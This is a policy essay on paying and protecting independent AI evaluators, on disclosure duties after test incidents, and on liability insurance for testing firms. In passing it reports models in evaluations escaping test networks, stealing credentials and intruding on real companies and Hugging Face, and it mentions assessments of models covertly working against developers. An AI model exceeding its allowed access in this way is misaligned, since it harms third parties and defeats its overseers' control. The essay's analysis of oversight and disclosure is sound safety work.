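The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has described the violations only in general terms, and the former employees dispute its description. A developer needs rules about confidential information, since an evaluator may also work with its competitors. But the dismissals could weaken outside evaluations even if OpenAI's account is correct. Balesni said in a post quoted by CNBC that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If an engineer no longer mentions suspicious logs, the evaluator may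 never know that it missed them.

According to the AI commentator Zvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help whichever account of the dismissals is correct, because employees would know what they could say and OpenAI could more easily show that someone had broken a rule.

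### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and sent a report to the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly put about half of 473 factories into the new system and left the rest in the old one. The new system had four parts:

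- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A common pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to wrongly report a reading as within the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The worst polluters made most of the cuts.

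The experiment can't show which part of the new system made reporting more truthful, because every factory in that system got all of the parts. Replacing bad auditors with good ones is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one.

Random assignment stopped factories from hiring lenient auditors, and the pool meant that auditors had no client to please. Neither change gave auditors much reason to climb a chimney and take a proper reading. The repeat measurements did, because an invented number might not match the second team's. They were probably essential to the reform, but proving that would take an experiment that introduced them separately from the other changes.

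#### Would it work for AI testing?

Repeat checks could be easier in AI testing than in Gujarat. A factory's smoke changes from day to day, but a developer can store an exact copy of the model it gave to the testing firm. A second team could rerun the tests with the same harness and catch an invented score, after allowing for random variation. It would be less likely to notice that the first firm had skipped an awkward test or worded its conclusion too gently, though these problems are more plausible than fabrication. No evidence suggests that AI testing firms invent results as Gujarat's auditors did, so a similar reform would probably reduce false reports less than it did there.

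Random assignment would be harder for AI developers than for Gujarat's factories. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, while only a handful of developers build frontier models, and perhaps two or three firms have the skills for a specialised biology test. A developer could then guess which firm it would get, and the firm would know that it would soon test the same developer again. The firm would still have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, particularly if the developer could offer it other work.

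The law also required Gujarat's factories to undergo audits, and a regulator received the results. The factories had a reason to cut pollution once the regulator could see the true figures. Most AI developers can still turn away a testing firm or release a model despite its warnings. Changing who pays would make reports more accurate, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to act on them.

### The credit-rating agencies

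Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors paid for the ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. In 1975 the SEC began officially recognising certain agencies, and financial rules came to rely on their ratings.

Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its highest rating in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), the official American inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis. Payment by issuers was not the only cause. The rating agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country, a mistake they could have made no matter who paid them.

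An older change in the credit rating market gives cleaner evidence. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's did not charge them for corporate bond ratings until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The study covers only two agencies, but this pattern is hard to explain without the change in who paid.

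Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of the credit ratings agencies, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. An AI developer could similarly ask several firms about their methods and hire the one likely to cause the least trouble. Official recognition might make this worse, because if a law accepted a report from any accredited firm, a developer would have no legal reason to choose a strict one.

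### Remedies for money, access and editorial control

#### Disclosure

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, relies heavily on disclosure. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, an evaluator needs adequate access, computing power and time, and should control its scope, methods and how it presents the results. It must also answer questions about conflicts of interest. Disclosure can be useful to readers. They learned from SecureBio's answers, for example, how little time it had with Astra.

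In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 leaves large loopholes. He writes that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that its rules allow donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator whose father has invested in the developer and funds the evaluator through a charity. The evaluator's sister works at the developer and offers him a much better-paid job there during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access to influence evaluators.

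A longer disclosure form could fairly easily close the loopholes about jobs and donors, but strict bans on personal ties would exclude many of the people who can do the work. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some of its evaluators have close personal relationships with people at those companies. Readers can take these ties into account, though they can't tell how much the ties affected a particular report. Disclosure is worth requiring, and even a five-person firm could manage it, but it doesn't make the firm any less dependent on the developer.

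#### Bans on fees that depend on the result

California's SB 813 bans such fees for IVOs. The history of credit rating agencies suggests that the rule should cover more than explicit contract terms. Before 2008, a bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view of a mortgage security and pay in full only for the rating it used. The agencies knew that a good rating would win the business, even if no contract said so. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the three largest agencies to charge for preliminary reviews even if the bank hired someone else.

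A ban on contingent fees in AI testing should therefore cover bonuses paid if the model is released and fees owed only if the developer uses the report. The ban would cost honest firms almost nothing, but it would not remove the pressure on a firm that receives a flat fee and worries about its next contract.

#### Pooled funding

If the four developers in the earlier example each paid $1 million into a common fund, none of them could cut the firm's income by withdrawing its own contract. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pool money in this way. CNBC reports that Anthropic also favours pooled or government funding in the long term, but is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent. Insurers could also pay for tests, although they would have their own interests.

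Someone independent of the developers has to control the pool, because if developers sat on its board and chose which firms received grants, they could still punish a critic together. Donations give METR a different kind of protection, and it accepted no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face attack. But small firms without METR's reputation may struggle to find donors.

#### Assignment by a public body

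Poosled funding alone does not stop developers from shopping for a lenient tester. If developers still choose the tester, testing firms have a reason to please them, whoever pays. Assigning testers to developers addresses this problem. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to study a system in which a public board would assign credit rating agencies to rate certain complex securities. The SEC did the study but never set up such a system. California's November recommendations include a suggestion that the state consider assigning AI evaluations.

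The assigning body would need to know which firms can test for biological risks and which can test for hacking, and it would need the power to make developers give the chosen firm access. There are too few firms for a purely random draw to make much sense, but an official could still choose the best-qualified firm without asking the developer for its preference.

#### Rotation

A testing firm that must be replaced after two years has less to gain from keeping the developer happy. The EU has tried this kind of rotation with agencies that rate some complex securities. Rotation suits AI testing poorly at present because there are few firms to choose from. Each new firm would also have to learn the developer's systems, and more outsiders would know the developer's secrets. A firm could instead rotate the people who lead its evaluations, which would be easier for a large firm such as Accenture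 than for one with five employees.

#### Several evaluators with equal access

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. It urged developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio. When several groups test the same model, a lenient report is easier to spot beside a stricter one, and a developer can't silence all criticism by excluding one critic.

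Equal access isn't enough without funding, though. After the financial crisis, the SEC required banks that arranged certain securities to give competing rating agencies access to the same information as the agency they hired. The competitors rarely used it to publish their own ratings, since nobody was paying them to. A similar rule for AI would work much better alongside a funding pool. The developer would also have to supply computing power and supervise more outside testers, but this would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

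#### Guaranteed editorial control

The open letter also asked developers to use evaluators with full editorial control. Developers can reasonably ask to remove trade secrets and instructions for attacks. A contract can allow this and still let the evaluator mark and explain every deletion and say whether the published evidence supports the conclusion. It could also send disputed deletions to someone outside both organisations. These terms take little staff time, so small evaluators could ask for them as well as large ones, but they may lack the bargaining power to get them unless a law or a common standard requires them.

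### What embedded evaluators can see and say

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months instead of testing a finished model from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

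OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the terms quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
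| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run, but had proposed a broader survey |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

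Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If someone else approaches them, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. After October's dismissals, an employee with a complaint might not want to talk to Apollo if OpenAI has to be involved.

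If an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may redact evidence that is confidential, but not simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its findings. These terms are a clear improvement on the summer review, when METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

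It still falls well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to retract quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

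Hiring four groups resembles the open letter's proposal for several evaluators, but each group has a different task. If Apollo judges covert behaviour too leniently, METR's study of one training run may not reveal it. Goodfire's position is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's. According to Zvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The prospect of being bought could influence an evaluator at least as much as a fee, and a disclosure form that covers only current contracts would not show it.

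At Anthropic, Accenture's evaluators are to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. They have been promised broader access than Apollo has at OpenAI, but Anthropic pays Accenture, which also has other business to protect. Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It has also been discussing a pilot that METR and other non-profits would fund themselves. METR would not depend on Anthropic for a fee, but Anthropic would still decide what METR could see.

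## What should a testing firm have to disclose after an incident, to whom and how soon?

The confidentiality terms that limit an evaluator's report can also limit what the evaluator may say after an accident. If a model breaks into a stranger's database during a test, a firm with a strict non-disclosure agreement may need its client's permission to warn the owner. Penetration testers have long had rules about whom to tell about a security flaw and when. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told a workshop that researchers who find flaws in AI models had no such rules.

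After an accident, the firm might have to tell the owner of the affected system, its own clients, a regulator and the public. They need different information, and some need it much sooner than others.

### Four recipients

The testing firm should first tell the owner of the affected system, who may be the only one able to limit the damage. After Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company, anyone with a copy could use them until the company changed them. A useful notice would include when the model got in, which internet addresses it came from, which accounts and data it touched, and whom to call. It doesn't need to identify an unreleased model or include the full transcript, which might expose other victims' passwords.

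The company that ran the model is best placed to send this notice because it has the logs. Anthropic ran the model in its own tests, and Irregular ran it in OpenAI's. OpenAI wrote that affected third parties "were notified", and Irregular wrote that it had "ensured" this, but neither said who sent the notice. If each company can assume that the other has notified the victim, the victim may not be told at all.

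The firm's clients need to know which of their runs used the faulty environment and whether the results still hold, even if their models did nothing wrong. Only the testing firm can tell them all, since clients can't see each other's tests. What it tells each client should leave out the other clients' names and scores. Irregular wants testing firms and developers to agree in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts, so that they don't have to negotiate it during an emergency.

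A regulator that received reports from both victims and testing firms might find out sooner that two reports describe the same incident. State attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI in a letter that the company had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. A regulator could also read logs that would be dangerous to publish. Politicians currently request this kind of information by letter. Casar (2026), a Texas congressman, complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he requested, and Blunt Rochester (2026), a senator from Delaware, asked Meta whether it had told any federal agency about its incident.

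The public needs less detail, and can usually wait until the victim has fixed the vulnerability. But it needs to know what happened, how many organisations the incident affected and whether it undermines any published test result. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the affected organisations, but promised to release a lightly redacted one from the PyPI incident. NPR (2026) reported that Meta would not give more details about what its model did.

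A developer can describe its own model's behaviour, but only the testing firm can say how many clients an incident involved. Irregular wrote in August that it had timed its post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". A reader could reasonably have concluded that no other developer was involved, but Google did not confirm its incident until 18 September. Irregular could have published the number of affected clients without naming any of them.

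### What should trigger a notice?

ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google told reporters it had no need to announce its incident because its safety checks had worked as intended. Gemini had stopped by itself after entering each company's system. That counts in the model's favour, but one of those companies had a password that Gemini could guess, and the company needed to know that even though Gemini had stopped. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google did notify authorities.

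The trigger for disclosure should depend on what the model did, because a company will often have a reason to think the outcome was acceptable. Three triggers would cover most of the accidents of 2026.

*Unauthorised contact with a real system* would mean logging in to a system, exploiting it, changing it or uploading something harmful to it without the owner's agreement. Loading a public web page would not count. Some cases would be borderline. In UK AISI's test, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol made a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet, but the setup failed and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted it. There was no victim to notify, though a regulator might still want to know.

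*Loss of a model or credentials.* The credentials could belong to the developer, like the API key that attackers stole from METR, or to a victim. In the same UK AISI test, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public. A testing firm would only need to report a stolen key for public models to the developer that issued it, but it should also report the theft of an unreleased model to a regulator.

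A testing firm may discover that earlier results came from a faulty environment, which can matter even if nobody outside the firm was harmed. For example, if a model could look up the answers online, its score may be too high, and a developer may have relied on that score when choosing safeguards. The firm's duty to disclose the fault is mainly to its clients, and also to the public if the developer has published the result.

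### Deadlines in existing rules

Other industries already work under reporting deadlines. Few of these would bind an AI testing firm, but they offer tested designs.

| Rule | Who must report | First notice | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Companies in listed sectors, mostly with at least 50 staff | Early warning to the authority within 24 hours | Fuller notice within 72 hours; final report a month later |
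| EU Cyber Resilience Act, from 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Early warning within 24 hours | Fuller notice within 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix for an exploited vulnerability is available, or a month after the fuller notice of a severe incident |
| GDPR: controller, which decides why and how to use personal data | The controller | To the regulator within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Further details in stages; notice to the people affected if the risk is high |
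| GDPR: processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf | The processor | To the controller "without undue delay" | No fixed schedule |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Laboratories that follow the standard | To clients where necessary, with no limit in hours | Recall of affected work where necessary |

NIS2 also requires companies to tell the recipients of their services about significant incidents where appropriate, according to *NIS 2 Incident Notification*, guidance from Ireland's cybersecurity authority, the NCSC. The authority can inform the public, or make the company do so, when this is in the public interest.

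The early warning can be brief. ILR, a Luxembourg regulator, explains that a company may send one before it can establish the incident's impact, even if the incident may turn out not to be significant. The authority then replies within 24 hours where possible. The directive's recitals (*NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*) add that reporting should not divert resources from handling the incident. An AI testing firm's first notice could likewise fit on one page and leave the cause for the final report.

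A testing firm that works for a developer is in a similar position to a data processor under the GDPR. After a breach, the processor tells the controller, and the controller has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to tell the regulator. European data protection authorities generally treat the controller as becoming aware when the processor informs it, so a slow processor delays the start of the 72 hours. An AI rule that copied this chain should give the testing firm its own deadline in hours.

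Unlike the cybersecurity rules, ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to consider whether a fault affected earlier results. However, it sets no fixed deadline for telling clients about an error. That may be tolerable for a wrong score, but not for a connection through which models can still attack third parties.

### The 2026 incidents under a 24-hour and a 72-hour rule

The published accounts usually give dates but not times, so the table can show only whether each notice would have met a deadline that started when the sender learned of the problem.

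| Notice | Sender learned of the problem | Sender gave notice | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to Irregular and the affected organisations | 24 July | 27 July | Missed | Depends on the time of day |
| Irregular to OpenAI | 27 July, from Anthropic | 29 July | Missed | Met |
| Irregular to Meta and Google | 27 July, from Anthropic | Late July | Unclear | Unclear |
| UK AISI to OpenAI | 28 July | 3 August | Missed | Missed |

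A 24-hour rule would have made the most difference to the victims of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic identified the incidents on a Friday and began telling people on the Monday, so the companies spent the weekend not knowing they should change their passwords. Compliance Kit's guide for businesses, *NIS2 Incident Reporting*, warns that NIS2's deadlines keep running over weekends. A five-person testing firm would need somebody on call, but that person would only have to send a short warning.

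When Irregular's duty to report would have started depends on what triggers it. On 27 July, Irregular knew that the environment had an open connection, but it may not have known that OpenAI's model had used it. A duty to report the faulty environment would have started that day, while a duty to report an attack would have started only when Irregular found the attack in its logs, perhaps on 29 July. Clients would therefore hear sooner if the firm had to report the fault first and the consequences later.

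Anthropic had reached only two of the three organisations by 30 July. An organisation that doesn't know the firm might sensibly ignore an email claiming that an AI model has entered its database. The rule should require the firm to make and record reasonable attempts to contact each victim, perhaps with help from a national cybersecurity agency that the victim is more likely to trust.

NIS2's 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines apply to notices to the authority, so neither would have forced Google to speak publicly. Public disclosure could have a later deadline, such as the one month NIS2 allows for a final report. If that month had begun at the end of July, Google's confirmation would still have come more than two weeks late.

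### Incidents nobody has noticed

Neither deadline would have started running for the January incident until August, because nobody knew about it before then. A deadline that starts when a firm becomes aware of an incident can shorten the time between discovery and notice, but nearly all the delay here came before discovery. Such a deadline also gives firms a reason not to look, since a firm that never searches has nothing to report. Anthropic searched voluntarily and then had to explain the four incidents it found.

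Even the point at which a firm becomes "aware" of an incident is open to argument. In another letter, Casar wrote that agents in OpenAI's own tests first crossed its internet boundary on 26 May, and that its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI let evaluations continue each time. A 72-hour deadline counted from the first alert would have expired on 30 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. If the 72 hours had been counted from when OpenAI understood what its agents had done, they would have started too late to prevent anything. A warning in June might not have prevented the attack either, but it would have let an outsider ask why the tests were still running.

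American health privacy rules treat a company as having discovered a data breach on the day it would have known about it with reasonable diligence. A similar rule for AI testing firms would stop a firm from getting extra time to disclose an incident because it hadn't read its alerts. But people would argue about what counts as diligence unless the rule also specified what a firm must do to notice problems.

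A duty to keep logs would preserve the evidence. For each run, the firm could record the time and destination of every outside connection. These records take up much less space than full transcripts, though the firm would also need the transcript to understand what the model did. Without a minimum retention period, the firm could delete both before anyone asked for them.

Monitoring would help firms discover incidents sooner, as it did at UK AISI. In a test meant to be offline, a simple alarm on outside connections would provide much of the monitoring needed. When a test deliberately includes internet access, a person or another model has to judge whether each action is allowed, which is harder and more expensive.

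A firm that finds a fault should have to search every past run that used the affected environment for anything monitoring missed. This search would be far narrower than Anthropic's second one, which covered transcripts from many environments. A small firm could begin as Anthropic did, with a cheap automated search for public addresses. It would first need a complete list of its runs so that the search missed none.

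### A retrospective right for clients

An opinion column in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, proposes disclosure terms for testing contracts. If a testing firm finds a serious fault in its infrastructure, a client could require it to check whether any of the client's past runs used the faulty setup and report the result. The firm would also have to warn the client without being asked, even if it found the fault during another client's test.

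Suppose a firm discovers in September that version 14 of its test environment had an open internet connection. A bank hired the firm in March and wants to know whether its test was affected. The firm could answer quickly if it had kept a record of each run with:

- the client, the date and an identifier for the run
- the version of the environment and harness
- the network access the run actually had
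- the approved targets, and whether the firm had checked their names against real domains
- the model and the safeguards that were switched on
- any services the run shared with other clients' tests
- the location of the transcript and network logs

The firm searches for version 14 and finds, say, 600 of the bank's 4,000 runs. It checks their network logs and finds that three runs reached outside addresses. Staff read the three transcripts, warn anyone the model attacked and tell the bank which scores to recheck. If the firm had recorded only the client and the date, it would have to work out which version each run had used, possibly with help from engineers who had since left.

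The entry for network access is the easiest to get wrong. In Irregular's case, a record copied from the plan would have repeated the mistake by listing "no internet". Before each run starts, the firm should try to reach an outside address from the run's environment and store the result.

When the client runs the tests, as Anthropic did, both companies would need to keep records. Irregular could say which version of an environment it had supplied, but Anthropic had the transcripts. Both sets of records would have to include the version number for anyone to connect them.

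Large developers can probably get answers from their testing firm already. Irregular told OpenAI, Meta and Google within days. The right to answers would help smaller clients more, because they have less leverage. It would do nothing for affected third parties, who have no contract with the firm. Clients would also still have to trust the firm's own search unless an inspector could check it.

### Confidential reports from staff

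Aviation has a system for learning from mistakes that haven't caused an accident. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which does not license or punish them. NASA removes identifying details and shares the lessons. If a person reports an accidental violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not fine them or suspend their licence, even if it learns of the violation from someone else. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and airlines must still notify investigators of accidents immediately.

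Protecting people who report incidents seems to make them report more. In *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*, Peter Majgård Nørbjerg writes that after Denmark introduced confidential reporting without punishment in 2001, reports from air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase shows that staff had been leaving many incidents unreported, though it does not prove that flying became safer.

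An engineer at an AI testing firm could use a confidential reporting scheme like those in aviation to report that a test network had been open for an hour before anyone noticed, although no model had used it. The scheme should protect the engineer from punishment by both the firm and the state. Anonymity would be harder to guarantee than in aviation, because readers could often guess which of a few dozen firms a report concerned. The organisation running the scheme might have to combine several reports before publishing. The scheme should exclude actual intrusions, as aviation schemes exclude accidents, so that a confidential report cannot replace a warning to the victim.

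### Objections to a disclosure duty

Testing firms hold secrets that developers have good reason to protect, including details of unreleased models and instructions for attacks. The need to protect them is a strong reason not to publish everything about an incident, but it hardly justifies failing to warn a victim, who needs only the facts about its own system. The firm's contract with its client should say that no confidentiality term prevents such a warning or a report to a regulator. The firm could give the client a copy of the notice, but the client should not be able to block it.

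A notice can also lead to a lawsuit, since a victim that never learns of an intrusion can't sue over it. Victims should still be told, but fear of being sued could make a firm's notices late and vague. In *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation*, Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti (2014) studied US federal lawsuits over data breaches and found that the odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times higher when people had suffered financial harm, and six times lower when the company had offered free credit monitoring. These are correlations, but they suggest that a firm may reduce its risk of being sued by helping the victim at once, for instance by paying for the investigation. Under NIS2, giving notice does not by itself increase a company's liability. An AI rule could do the same while leaving the victim free to sue over the intrusion.

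A harder objection is that compulsory reports might replace candid voluntary ones. Anthropic published far more than any likely law would have required, and a company facing penalties might let its lawyers cut a report down to the minimum. But voluntary disclosure also misses serious cases. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that American listed companies had disclosed with attacks they had withheld and that later came to light. Share prices fell by about 0.7% after news of the disclosed attacks and 3.6% after news of the withheld ones. Investors may partly have been punishing the secrecy, but we would also expect this gap if companies hid their worst attacks.

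Disclosing quickly can also lead to mistakes. Anthropic later withdrew its early claims about what its models had believed, and explained that its wish to disclose quickly had limited its analysis. A deadline could produce more mistakes of this kind if firms had to explain the cause in their first report, but this is less of a problem if they only have to report which systems the model entered and when.

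The best evidence that notification helps victims comes from American laws that make companies tell people about stolen personal data. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared states that adopted these laws at different times and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. People may have protected themselves after a notice, or companies may have improved their security to avoid having to send one. The effect is modest, and nobody has tested whether it would be larger in AI testing. It might be, because a company told that its password is exposed can do more about it than a person whose Social Security number has been stolen.

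Developers and testing firms could both report the same event. Frontier AI laws already require developers to report some incidents, though most of the 2026 intrusions would have fallen below their thresholds. Only one company needs to send the first warning, and it should be the one that ran the model. Taylor Wessing explains that under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers report through a single platform, which sends the report to both the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. AI companies could share a similar form, with a box to show who has already contacted the victim.

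Final reports should be separate, because the two companies may disagree. Irregular traced all the incidents to one scenario, while Anthropic described several. A regulator that received only a joint report approved by both companies' lawyers might never have learned of the difference.

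## Would compulsory insurance make testing firms safer?

A company that is promptly warned about an intruding model may still have to bear the damage itself, because the testing firm may not have enough money to pay for it. A shortage of money can also make the firm less careful beforehand, as *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains. An owner with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, since either would take everything the owner has.

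Suppose a testing firm has $2 million in assets, and its hacking tests have a 1% chance each year of doing $50 million of harm to outsiders. By spending $100,000 a year on isolating and monitoring its test networks, the firm could cut that chance to 0.2%. The precaution would reduce the expected harm by

(1% − 0.2%) × $50 million = $400,000

which is four times what it costs. But the firm can't lose more than its $2 million, so its own expected loss falls by only

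(1% − 0.2%) × $2 million = $16,000

A firm that cared only about money would skip the precaution. It would need assets of $12.5 million before the precaution paid for itself.

The firm also has a reason to take on work it should refuse. Without the precaution, its tests impose $500,000 of expected harm on outsiders each year but cost the firm only $20,000 in expected liability. It would therefore accept the work for a profit of $50,000.

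These figures assume that the firm is liable for any harm it causes. Under negligence law, a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing, and Shavell shows that this gives it a stronger incentive to take care. In this example, the precaution would then save the firm the whole $20,000 instead of $16,000, which is still far too little to persuade the firm to take it.

Shavell's argument doesn't explain the accidents of 2026 very well. Irregular had raised roughly $80 million, and *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, says the incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta caused no reported damage. Irregular could probably have paid for losses on that scale. The argument applies better to a five-person firm that runs equally dangerous tests, or to a much worse accident. Even then, Shavell's model leaves out some of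 the owners' reasons to be careful, such as keeping their clients.

### When would cover change the firm's decision?

Suppose the law makes the firm buy $50 million of liability cover, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims. If the insurer can see whether the firm has taken the precaution, the premium is $500,000 without it and $100,000 with it. Spending $100,000 on the precaution now cuts the firm's premium by $400,000.

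An insurer that can't tell careful firms from careless ones has to charge them all the same premium. The precaution then saves the firm no money, because it doesn't lower the premium and the insurance covers the $2 million the firm would otherwise have at risk. In this case, compulsory insurance makes the firm less careful than it would be without insurance.

| Cover | Does the premium depend on care? | What the $100,000 precaution saves the firm | Does the firm take it? |
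|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not relevant | $16,000 | No |
| $50 million | Yes | $400,000 | Yes |
| $50 million | No | Nothing | No |
| $5 million | Yes | About $56,000 | No |
| $11 million | Yes | About $103,000 | Yes |
| $50 million, excluding harm by AI | Not for this harm | About $16,000 | No |

So a limit well below $50 million can be enough to change the firm's decision, but $5 million is not. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives another reason to require less than full cover. Some people can't afford the premium even though their activity does more good than harm, especially if its benefits don't come to them as money. Shavell's example is driving. A non-profit that tests models for free is in much the same position, because its findings may be very valuable to the public but bring in no fees to pay for insurance.

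Whether compulsory insurance would make testing firms safer depends on what the insurer can observe. Insurers can check equipment more easily than behaviour (Shavell 1986). An inspector can test a closed network, for example, but would find it much harder to know whether the engineer on duty reads the alerts overnight.

Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* suggests questions for insurers to ask about autonomous systems, including whether a named person is accountable for each system, what access controls it has and whether the company has a written policy on AI use. A testing firm could answer all of these well and still leave a network connection open, so insurers would need to test the network as well as send a questionnaire.

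Shavell also considers extending liability to someone who has more money and some control over the injurer. For a testing firm, that would usually be the developer. If the developer had to pay whatever the firm could not, it would have a strong financial reason to insist on the $100,000 precaution, and the firm would not have to buy a large policy. The developer could also add the firm to its own insurance. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* advises companies to examine such terms closely, because responsibility is split when a developer, an evaluation vendor and a customer each control part of a system. The drawback is that the firm would depend on the developer for insurance as well as fees and access.

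### Would existing policies pay for an intrusion?

A testing firm may already hold several kinds of insurance. Professional indemnity insurance, which Americans call errors and omissions cover, pays for claims that the firm did its work badly. Cyber insurance mainly pays for losses from attacks on the policyholder's own systems, such as lost business and the cost of forensic investigations. General liability insurance covers bodily injury and property damage. None of these policies was designed for a firm whose own model breaks into someone else's computer.

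*When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, considers how each policy might apply to an attack by an AI agent.

| Policy | Would it pay for the intrusion? |
|---|---|
| Cyber policy of the company the model enters | Probably, because typical wording covers unauthorised access by anyone or anything |
| Cyber policy of the business running the model | Not automatically; it may have to cover "system failure", and the facts must fit that definition |
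| Professional indemnity policy of that business | Perhaps, if the business failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to the intrusion |
| General liability policy of that business | Uncertain; it depends on the legal basis of the victim's claim |

The victim's own cyber policy is the most likely to pay, but many small organisations don't have one. General liability insurance is especially poorly suited to covering stolen data, because standard American policies don't count electronic data as tangible property.

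Many policies also exclude harm that the policyholder caused on purpose. A testing firm deliberately tells a model to attack, so an insurer might refuse to pay. The firm could reply that it meant the model to attack a simulation and never authorised an attack on a real company. Stewarts argues that an AI agent's apparently deliberate act should not count as intentional wrongdoing by the company, since only people have intentions, but courts have not settled the question.

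Payment can also depend on how the insurer counts accidents. Suppose one open connection leads to six intrusions, each costing the victim $80,000, and the firm pays the first $100,000 of every event. The insurer pays $380,000 if the intrusions count as one event and nothing if they count as six. For very large losses, the firm would prefer six events, because a separate payout limit might then apply to each. Irregular and Anthropic already count their incidents differently, so a dispute over the count could easily arise.

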